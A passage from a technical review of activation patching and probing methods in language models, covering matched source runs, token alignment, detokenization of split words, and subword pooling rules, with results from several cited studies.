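The shortfall probably arose because, by those layers, information from the target's "small" had already reached "big", and patching "small" could not undo that. The extra patch at "big" replaces what the model had added there. By itself, that patch achieved little, scoring between 0.03 and 0.34 in four models and −1.99 in the other.

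Wang then patched "big" with a state from an unrelated item and left the other two patches matched. The score fell in all 142 cases and was negative on average in every model. But unrelated items usually define their word as something other than "big", so this swap changed the token as well as the context. Wang notes that only a source with the same token in that position could separate the two effects.

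### Source runs that differ in one factor

The cleanest way to find out which difference matters is to vary one at a time. This is easiest in arithmetic, where the experimenter can list everything that the answer depends on. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to extract a single digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, where $D = 0$ is the ones digit. The answer is

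$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. Each character in the numbers is a separate token. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ not seen in training.

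The formula suggests computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to look for each intermediate quantity, and they report $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that a probe predicts. At the position of $D$, which comes last in the prompt, probes read $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$, both before and after rounding, with 0.96. Predicting the same quantities directly from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50.

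These probe results are weaker evidence for the procedure than they look, because probes could also read much of the same information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well. Training improved the readout but was not necessary for a high score.

To get a first indication of what the networks use, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to $D$. Accuracy fell to 32.06% when they blocked it in every layer and to 35.06% when they blocked it in layers 1 to 9, but it stayed at 99.75% when they blocked it only in layers 4 to 9. The attention to $D$ that matters for accuracy therefore occurs in the early layers.

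Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read at $D$, in every layer, and left the state at $D$ itself alone. Attention computes a key and a value from each state. The key affects how much attention the position receives, and the value is the content passed on. They call the receiving run the "source" and the supplying run the "donor", so their "source" is the target run in this report.

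For each target that a network answered correctly, they chose three source runs. One differed from the target only in $N$, one only in $B$ and one only in $D$, and all had a different answer from the target's.

| The source differs in | Target's answer kept (%) | Source's answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| $B$ only | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| $D$ only | 0.00 | 99.84 |

The target is again $N = 255$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$, and the source has $N = 100$, which gives a rounded quotient of 6. If the output positions read the quotient from $D$, the patch should change the answer from 15 to 6. Patches of this kind changed no answers, even though a probe can read the quotient at $D$.

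The $D$-only runs could not have shown this. Changing $D$ changes both $B^D$ and the quotient, so a network that passed the quotient along would also have switched to the source's answer. An experimenter who varied only $D$ would have seen 99.84% of answers change, and might have thought this confirmed what the probes suggested. The $B$-only runs are less decisive than the $N$-only runs when $D = 0$, because the quotient is then $N$ in any base.

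The null results are convincing because the same patch on the same targets changed nearly every answer when $D$ differed, so the intervention worked. Every source also had a different answer from its target, so an effect could have shown up. When Darade and Thorat patched layer 1 alone, using sources that differed in $D$, 67.63% of answers switched to the source's (42.72% to 81.13% across the three networks). The output positions therefore read $D$ in more than one layer.

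The result concerns only what the output positions read at $D$. A network might still compute the quotient at the output positions, and Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there. Their search for the important attention connections suggests that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reach the output positions by separate routes. Networks restricted to about a fifth of the connections still answered 93.40% of the problems correctly.

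### Lining up the positions

Copying a state from position $i$ to position $i$ makes sense only if the position plays the same role in both texts. If the source word has two subwords and the target word has one, every later token shifts by one position. Researchers usually discard such pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of damaged prompts, limits patching to replaced and misspelt words because dropping or adding words changes the number of tokens, and it excludes any replacement or misspelling that also changes that number.

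These exclusions remove many candidates. Scott and colleagues began with 190 candidate pairs of meanings and kept between 66 and 86, depending on the model. Punzo and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs, of which 16,305 were plausible sentences. Of those, 9,532 had a single-token noun and a single-token verb in all four models they studied.

For research on split words, the bigger problem is that pairs containing them get excluded. Scott, Boguraev, Wang, Punzo and their colleagues all patched single-token words, and tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so their results may not carry over to words in several pieces. An experimenter who wants to study "Needle", split into "Need" and "le", has to pair it with another two-token word and match the surrounding text token for token.

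Texts of different lengths can also be made equal. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) fills the shorter segments with padding tokens, which normally mark empty space. Padding can itself change the model's answer, so the researchers discard items with a logit difference above 5 after alignment. This limit is loose, because a shift of 5 in one logit changes a token's odds by a factor of almost 150. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, avoided the problem partly by choosing a model that never writes out its reasoning before answering, so every prompt keeps to a fixed template.

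Copying a state to a different position has another drawback, because the state also contains information about its original position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, and a patch copies both. Other models handle position inside attention, but their states can still acquire information about it.

Scott and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a word's position affects its state. They compared the states at "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" in Llama-3.2-3B. In middle layers, such pairs had a median cosine distance of 0.223, against 0.546 for ambiguous words used with two different meanings. Moving a word also changes its role and what precedes it, so position accounts for only part of the 0.223.

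A model may also represent a word's place among other words. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, gave GPT-2 Small sequences of seven random words, each one to three tokens long. A probe on the state at a word's last subword roughly predicted the word's place in the sequence, even among words that ended at the same token position. Nanda calls the experiment rough and did not test whether the model uses this information. The probe may have succeeded partly by detecting tokens that begin with a space. If the source and target words have the same number of subwords and follow texts with the same number of tokens and the same word boundaries, their token positions and their places among the words both match.

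When the source and target positions can't match, extra source runs can separate the effect of position from that of content. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) does this for image models by comparing states copied from the same image, from another image at the same positions, and from the same image with its positions shuffled. The comparison showed that the copied states restored position, not image content. An equivalent test for a word would copy the state of an unrelated word at the source's position. If this works as well as copying the intended word's state, the effect probably comes from position.

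Even when the source and target texts are the same length, it can be unclear where in the target a state should go. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions whose options change places. Suppose "white" is option A in the source and option B in the target. The state after "white" in the source could go after "white" in the target, which matches the content, or after option A in the target, which matches the letter.

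Whether copying by content or by letter restores more of the source's answer score depends on the model. With the contents moved, copying whole states by content restored 0.70 of the score in Llama-3.2-3B, while copying by letter restored 0.18. In Qwen3-8B, copying by content restored 0.71 and copying by letter restored 0.91.

Wong and colleagues also copied only the component that a probe for "this option is correct" reads. Matching by letter gave effects of 0.38 to 0.87, while matching by content gave effects near zero or below. They conclude that this component is tied more to the letter than to the content. But if "white" is the right answer, it is right in both texts, whichever letter it has, so matching by content replaces "correct" with "correct". This should have little effect even if the model relies heavily on that component. Before choosing a correspondence, it helps to check that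 the probed property has different values at the two positions.

### Items the model gets right

If the model gives the same answer to both texts, a patch can't move the output from one answer to the other, and the denominator of the normalised effect is close to zero. Experimenters therefore usually keep only the pairs on which the unpatched model behaves as intended. Punzo and colleagues required the model's output to favour living things after one verb and lifeless things after the other. Between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 aligned pairs met this requirement, depending on the model.

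This filter restricts the conclusion to the pairs that pass it. Darade and Thorat lost almost no pairs, because their networks were nearly always right. Punzo and colleagues lost half of theirs, so their results describe the model when it succeeds. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, so some of the remaining pairs probably passed by luck. To reduce this problem, Punzo and colleagues also required a minimum difference between the two preferences for the pairs they used to find the relevant components.

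Wang kept only items on which the familiar meaning lowered the model's preference for the new one, which left 14 items for one model and 32 for each of the others. The filter should use only the unpatched outputs, because choosing items by how well the patch worked would inflate the measured effect.

### Replaced words and added noise

Meng and colleagues avoided the search for matched pairs by adding noise to the subject's starting vectors. Both runs then have the same tokens, so their positions line up. But the noise disturbs all the information about the subject at once, so a patch that restores the correct answer could be restoring any part of that information.

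Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing the subject with another of equal length. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they patched the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

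A second task helps explain the gap. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended mostly to "John", which was now the right name. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads divided their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

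Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the full effect after a replacement but only 49% of it after noise. The noise evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda suspect this is because the training data contained no such inputs.

They recommend replacing words where possible, and using noise when the tokens can't be aligned or no comparable word exists. They don't dismiss every result obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words produced a sharper peak than noise did.

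The choice of word to replace also affects which heads patching finds. Replacing the second "John" leaves both names in the text and changes only which one is repeated. With this replacement, patching single heads identified just one of the three main heads that copy the name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method identified all three.

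## Which subword holds the word

Even with a matched pair, the experimenter still has to choose where to patch a word that the tokenizer has split. The state at the last subword, such as "le" in "Needle", can reflect the whole word, but only after earlier layers have combined the subwords there, a process called *detokenization*. The information a patch copies from the last subword therefore depends on how far detokenization has progressed by the patched layer.

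### Reading the word from its last subword

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the states of Llama 2-7B and three similar models represent whole words. They built nonwords by shuffling the subwords of 10,000 English words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They classified each state by its nearest neighbours among labelled states. In Llama 2, the classifier distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last subword, but only 61% at the second-to-last subword of longer words. Guessing gives 50%. If the classifier had only detected subwords that often occur together, it should have done well at both positions.

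To find out which word a state holds, one experiment copied the state from a word's last subword into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where it replaced X at the model's input. A word counted as decoded if the model wrote out all of its subwords. States from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 produced the right word in 64% of cases. For most words 3 to 5 layers were enough, though some needed up to 15. About 23% of the multi-token words were not decoded from any layer.

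Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words are missing from the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words in the MLPs that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. Some of the failures may instead come from the test, which gives the model states it never received as input during training. The last subword is a good default, but it may not hold every word.

They also tested whether the model uses what it assembles there. They split one-token country names in two and asked Llama 2 for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of layers, cut accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random cut it only to 74%.

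In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to name the token at a position and the tokens shortly before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last subword of words such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It also dropped at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star". This drop is a side effect of detokenization.

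Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a representation of the word overwriting the information about its pieces. But they trained their probes on a random sample of all tokens, so if word endings encode their tokens differently, that could also look like lost information. Either way, the state at "astern" changes within a few layers, so a patch in layer 1 copies something quite different from a patch in layer 10.

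A model can sometimes identify a name before reaching its last subword. Feucht and colleagues point out that "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to suggest the Eiffel Tower. If the name is that predictable, an earlier subword may already carry much of the information the experimenter wants to patch.

### Whole words and artificial splits

These studies show where the word is decodable. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter patched individual components to find out how it gets there. They collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B and ran each word both whole and split, with nothing before it except a marker for the start of the text. The whole word supplies a reference that a naturally split word lacks. They call the similarity between the two runs *canonicity*:

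$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{last}}^{(30)}(\text{split}),\; h^{(30)}(\text{whole})\right)$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two states, and it equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter number the 32 layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second-to-last and their "layer 1" is the second.

The word "advanced" illustrates what canonicity measures. When it is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model makes much the same predictions as for the whole word, including "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

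The patching experiments use pairs of splits, one that works well and one that doesn't. Some pairs share the last subword, such as "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). Others share the first, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). The successful split is always the source and the failed one is the target. The score is the normalised effect, where $y$ is the similarity between the state at the target's last subword and the state for the source's whole word. For "poor" and "error", it measures how much the patch moves the state at the end of "error" towards the model's state for "poor".

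The similarity $y$ averaged about 0.43 in the target and 0.95 in the source, so a patch that closes 53% of the gap raises it to about 0.71.

### Attention first, then the MLP

The pairs that share "or" as their last subword follow the same-word design, so any difference at that subword must come from what attention has brought over from "po" or "err". Patching the last subword had no effect before layer 1. Replacing the output of layer 1's attention component closed 53% of the gap, more than replacing any other single component.

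The same patch also changed the model's predictions. After patching, 27.6% of targets had the same most likely next token as the source's whole word, up from 3.5%. When Busigin and Pinter took the attention output from an unrelated word, the share was 3.9%, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

In the pairs that share "fo", the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs in the two runs were nearly the same (average cosine 0.95). Replacing the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%.

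Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on a signal about the earlier subword and the MLP combines it with the last subword. Three attention heads account for most of the signal, and patching all three at once closed 39% of the gap. The heads' output at the last subword points only very weakly towards the whole word's starting vector (cosine 0.053), so attention doesn't supply a complete representation of the word.

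The evidence for the MLP's part is a little weaker. The tokens "lder" and "od" are different, so the patched MLP output might carry "lder" by itself rather than a combined "folder". A source that ends in "lder" but begins differently would help tell these apart. Still, zeroing the layer-1 MLP's output at the last subword lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so this component contributes to the result.

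Attention also connects neighbouring whole words, so the layer-1 effect might not be specific to split words. To check, Busigin and Pinter made 1,000 sequences of two whole words, paired so that the second word was the same, as in "the cat" and "a cat". They scored both conditions by similarity to the source run's state at layer 30, because a two-word sequence has no single-token reference. The attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for two-word sequences. A subword therefore takes far more from the token before it at this layer than a whole word does.

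### Longer words and other models

Words of three or more subwords need more layers. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six subwords and paired words that differ only in the first, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole state at the last subword, one layer at a time. Patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two subwords, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. When only the middle of three subwords differed, layer 3 was enough.

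The subwords in between relay part of the signal. "Ic" and "ipa" are the same tokens in both words, but their states soon reflect whether "ant" or "part" came first. To measure this, the researchers copied states in the reverse direction, from the failed split into the successful one, at the middle positions. Copying at each position made a difference for only two or three layers, and those layers came about one layer later with each successive position.

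Replacing all the middle states at once reduced canonicity at the last subword by up to 9% in three-subword words and 21% in five-subword words. In the longer words, this reduction was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each state separately, which suggests that the middle states partly compensate for each other. Patching them one at a time can therefore understate their combined importance.

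The depth also depends on how a model represents position. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models and put the depth at 1 to 5 layers for those with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) and 5 to 10 layers for those with learned positions. RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Learned positions are trained vectors that models such as GPT-2 add to the token embeddings before the first layer. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which weakens attention as distance grows. The table gives the first layer at which a patch on the last subword closes 80% of the gap.

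| Models | Two subwords | Three subwords | Four subwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with RoPE | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| of which Llama 2-7B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 (ALiBi) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Five with learned positions | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |
| of which GPT-2 XL | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Twelve models is a small sample, but two of them are fairly closely matched. GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the same text collection and use the same tokenizer. For two subwords, GPT-J, which has RoPE, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo reaches it at layer 5. GPT-J is also larger, with 6 billion parameters to GPT-Neo's 1.3 billion. Busigin and Pinter suspect that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the preceding subword in a single step, but they haven't tested this.

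The figures for GPT-2 XL fit the older results on factual recall. Meng and colleagues found a large average effect at the subject's last token at layer 15, and most two- and three-subword words should be complete by that layer.

### Words that are naturally split

Busigin and Pinter excluded every word that the tokenizer always splits, because such a word has no whole-word state to compare with. The excluded words include rare words, technical terms and many proper names. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because these are the words an experimenter is most likely to have trouble with.

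The results for artificial splits may not apply to natural ones. Throughout training, "northeastern" appears as the same four pieces, while "poor" rarely appears as "po" and "or". This familiarity could make the pieces of a natural split easier for the model to combine. But tokenizers mostly split words because they are rare, so the model may have learned less about them.

Kaplan and colleagues did study naturally split words, and they also found that the last subword represents most of them within a few layers. They did not show that the same attention and MLP components are responsible. They decoded artificially split words best at around layer 15 and naturally split ones at layers 5 to 7, but these depths are not directly comparable because the decoding methods differed.

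It makes sense to check each word before patching, for example by using the repetition prompt on the unpatched source run, and to analyse separately the words that fail. If the last subword doesn't hold the word, a patch there may have no effect even though the model uses the word's meaning.

Busigin and Pinter offer a check that takes less compute, a linear probe that predicts from an early layer whether a split will succeed. In natural sentences, the probe for Llama 2 ranked a successful split above a failed one about 97% of the time. But they trained and tested it only on the best and worst fifths of their artificial splits, so its accuracy on a name like "Needle" is unknown.

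### Patching too early

Suppose the source word is "po" + "or", the target word is "fo" + "od", and the experimenter patches only the last subword. Before the first layer, the state at "or" contains no information about "po", so a run patched at that point continues with "fo" + "or", which is neither word. A null result from this patch is not evidence about whether the model uses the meaning of "poor".

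The table above gives a rough minimum depth for the patch. In Llama 2, a patch at layer 1 on a four-subword word would copy an unfinished state, while one at layer 6 should copy most of the word. The layer also has an upper limit, because the patch must come before later positions have read the information they use from the word.

Patching the first subword has the opposite timing. In the pairs that share a last subword, copying the first subword's state at the input closed most of the gap in all twelve models. The effect faded by about layer 2 or 3 in the RoPE models but lasted through layers 5 to 8 in those with learned position embeddings. After that, the last subword no longer takes information from the first. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that in two-subword words, attention from the last subword to the first is strong for two or three layers and then falls by up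 to about 90%.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, avoided unfinished states by patching a range of layers. They gave Llama 2-7B a source prompt to translate a German word, such as the one for "book", into Italian, and a target prompt to translate a French word, such as the one for "lemon", into Chinese. They then replaced the state at the French word's last subword with the state at the German word's last subword, at some layer $j$ and every later layer.

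The model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" when $j$ was anywhere from 0 to 15. Starting at layer 0 works because the patch also supplies the finished states from later layers, so success at $j = 0$ doesn't show which layer mattered. The point where the patch stops working is more informative, because it suggests that the last position in the prompt has received the information it needs from the word by layer 16.

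### Earlier subwords that stay in place

Even a well-timed patch on the last subword leaves the target's other subwords unchanged, and later positions can attend to them directly. The drop that Kaplan and colleagues measured was in the last subword's attention to the first, so it doesn't limit what later positions attend to.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models use two routes to copy a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", some attention heads, called token heads, attend to "window", the next token to be written. Others, called concept heads, attend to "ane", where the model represents the word as a whole.

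They disabled each group in turn while the model completed lists of words. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy. Without the token heads, it failed to copy random tokens but could still translate. It could copy English words as long as one of the two groups was intact. The pattern was similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

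How much the unpatched subwords matter therefore depends on the task. In translation, patching the last subword should replace most of what the later computation uses. The results of Dumas and colleagues are consistent with this, at least for the words in their study that were split. If the model has to repeat or spell the word, it can still copy the target's first subword, so a small patching effect doesn't mean that the model ignores the state at the last subword.

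### Patching all the subwords

Patching every subword closes the direct route. If the word occupies positions $p$ to $q$ in both texts, the experimenter sets

$$h_i^{(l)} := h_i^{(l)}(x_s) \quad \text{for every } i = p, \dots, q$$

in the target run. No later position can then read the target's own version of any subword above layer $l$. Information that it read in earlier layers stays, as with any patch.

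Patching all the subwords reveals less about where the model holds the word. If the two texts differ only in this word, the patch trivially succeeds before the first layer, as in any different-word design. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing every position of a layer always reproduces the source's output if the texts have the same length and their positions line up. Replacing only some positions may not, because the output still depends on the others. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

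The two patches are most useful together. If patching all of a word's subwords at layer 8 has an effect of 0.80 and patching only the last one has an effect of 0.75, the last subword carries nearly everything that later computation uses from the word. If patching the last one has an effect of only 0.20, either the model had not finished combining the subwords at layer 8 or later positions read the earlier subwords directly.

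Replacing the last subword at layer 8 and all later layers, as Dumas and colleagues did, would help decide between the two explanations. This supplies the finished word regardless of what the target's earlier subwords contribute. If the effect rises to about 0.80, the word was incomplete, but if it stays near 0.20, direct reading is the likelier explanation.

Patching all the subwords requires both words to have the same number of subwords. The experimenter can use only pairs with equal counts, or can copy last subword to last subword, as Dumas and colleagues did, and accept that any earlier subwords in the target remain unpatched. A probe that averages over a word's subwords does not need equal counts, because the average is a vector of the same size for any number of subwords.

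When the two words have different numbers of subwords, the code has to find the last subword separately in each text. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for patching methods, swaps the two texts' token positions. The swap has no effect when the subword counts match, but on 19 of CausalGym's 29 tasks the code used a wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

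They reran these tasks on five small models. One of the methods patches a single direction, the difference between the average states of two classes. Its median score, as a fraction of the score for patching the whole state, ranged across the models from 0.58 to 0.78 with the error and from 0.96 to 0.98 with the positions corrected. Printing the token at each patched position for a few pairs of unequal length would have revealed the error.

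## Probes that average over a word's subwords

A linear probe needs an input of fixed size, but words vary in how many subwords they have. Researchers who probe words therefore choose a pooling rule, which turns the states of all a word's subwords into a single vector. Averaging is a common choice, but it is poorly suited to patching because the probe reads every subword, while the patch often replaces only the last one.

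### Four pooling rules

Let a word have $k$ subwords, with states $h_1, \dots, h_k$ at some layer. Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, compare these four rules, among others:

$$h_{\text{first}} = h_1 \qquad h_{\text{last}} = h_k \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j \qquad h_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j h_j$$

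The last formula is attention pooling. Its weights add up to 1 and depend on the states:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{q \cdot h_m}}$$

The researcher trains the vector $q$ together with the probe, so these weights belong to the probe, not to the model's attention heads. If a word has only one subword, all four rules give the same vector.

For a linear probe, averaging the states amounts to averaging the scores, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe:

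$$w \cdot h_{\text{mean}} + b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(w \cdot h_j + b\right)$$

With a linear probe, each subword contributes a score, and their average doesn't show which subwords produced the result. The result of a probe with a hidden layer can't be split into subword scores.

Agarwal, Fincke and their co-authors show why no fixed position suits every language. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, splits "attacked" into "attack" and "ed", so the first subword names the event. It splits the Arabic word for "and he attacked" into "and" and "he attacked", so the last subword names the event. Event detectors trained on English and tested on Arabic news had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 42.0 with the first subword, 53.3 with the last, 44.3 with the mean and 58.0 with attention pooling.

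On Korean text the order reversed, and detectors trained on another language scored 65.4 on the first subword and 40.4 on the last. Detectors trained on Korean scored 74.7 and 74.5, so most of the gap came from moving a detector between languages. The transferred detectors' scores are therefore weak evidence about where the information is.

### Comparisons on single words

*Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) tests nine pooling rules in nine languages on XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. Its small probes have one hidden layer and are trained on the sixth of each model's twelve layers. The table gives some accuracies for mBERT.

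| Task | First (%) | Last (%) | Mean (%) | Attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, case of nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Czech, gender of adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| English, form of verbs | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Arabic, case of nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Korean, part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| English, part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

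A probe that reads only the first subword does badly in languages that mark grammar with endings, such as Finnish and Czech. Reading the last subword worked better than reading the mean on 11 of the 14 grammatical tasks in mBERT, but in XLM-RoBERTa it was better on six, worse on six and tied on two. A probe that learned its own weights for the subwords gave the last one the highest weight in more than 80% of words.

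Whether a probe averages subwords matters little for English parts of speech, partly because mBERT splits only 14.3% of English words, compared with 75.7% of Korean words. Accuracy over all English words therefore mostly reflects unsplit words, which have the same representation with or without averaging. Measuring how a probe handles split words requires scoring them separately.

Both of these models use bidirectional attention. A probe that reads only the first subword would probably do even worse in a left-to-right model, because the first subword's representation can't reflect the rest of the word.

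There is less word-level evidence for left-to-right models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, most of them left-to-right, and always used the last subword because of earlier work on detokenization. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how language models and people group concepts, averages over a word's subwords because this gave the most consistent results across prompts. *LAMB* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison on Latin models, in which the average accuracy for grammatical features was 80.16% with the last subword, 79.36% with the first and 77.64% with the mean.

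### Comparisons on longer texts

Larger comparisons on left-to-right models pool over whole passages rather than a word's subwords. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance.

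| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four part-means | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Weighted by the model's own attention | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of each word's last subword | 0.7665 | 0.7742 | 0.7657 | 0.7688 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
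| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

The first token is a marker that opens every passage, so its state carries no information about the text.

The winning rule cuts the passage into four equal parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. In a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, this gives every token within about 3% of the weight it has in a plain average. Yet the two rules' scores differ by 0.0099, which is more than the 0.0060 between the plain average and the last token. Two of the properties used much shorter texts, which may explain some of this difference. Even so, a gap of 0.0060 is not a good reason to prefer averaging when two nearly identical rules can differ by more. The difference between the plain average and the last token is also not significant in the benchmark's own test.

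Averaging only the last subword of each word gave almost the same result as averaging all tokens. This suggests that the earlier subwords add little, but the two averages largely overlap because most English words are single tokens.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The better rule depended on the property.

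| Property | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only Llama's and Gemma's losses on truthfulness were significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt for sentiment because reviewers express sentiment throughout a review.

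Whether the mean or the last token works better can also depend on the layer. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that their simplest probe did about equally well with either in early layers, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers the last token reached about 0.8 and was generally better than the mean, possibly because information from the other tokens takes several layers to reach the last one, while an average includes it from the start.

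Averaging can also work clearly better than using the last token alone. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) searches the records of AI agents for the step at which a task went wrong. On one dataset, its basic method found the right step 39.15% of the time when it averaged over a step's tokens and 29.10% of the time when it used only the last token.

These texts are far longer than a word, and the last subword of a word has to combine much less information than the last token of a passage. The numbers therefore don't apply to words, but the reason for the differences does. An average can include information spread over several positions, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes pooling as recovering signal that no single position retains. Patching one position may not replace such information.

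### How far a patch moves the average

A probe that averages over a word's subwords reads a vector that the model does not store at any position. Later layers take $h_1, \dots, h_k$ as separate inputs. An attention head that attended equally to the word's subwords would compute something close to the average, but the probe's accuracy doesn't imply that such a head exists. If patching the average into the last subword's position failed to have the expected effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model doesn't normally produce such a vector there.

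Now suppose that the experimenter patches the last subword and reads the pooled probe at the same layer. The target word's other subwords keep their states. If $s$ is the probe's score, the constant $b$ cancels, and the patch changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \frac{w \cdot \left(h_k(x_s) - h_k(x_t)\right)}{k}$$

When a word has three subwords, the score moves by a third of the difference at the last subword, and when it has six, by a sixth. Reading the probe at a later layer doesn't add any change from the other subwords, since the patch can't change earlier positions.

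Dividing $\Delta s$ by the full gap between the two words' pooled scores shows how much of the probed difference the patch delivers. For words with equal numbers of subwords,

$$C = \frac{w \cdot \left(h_k(x_s) - h_k(x_t)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w \cdot \left(h_j(x_s) - h_j(x_t)\right)}$$

This is the normalised effect with the pooled score as the output. It can be close to 1 or close to 0, and you can't tell which from the pooled scores of the unpatched words.

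### Two pairs with the same averages

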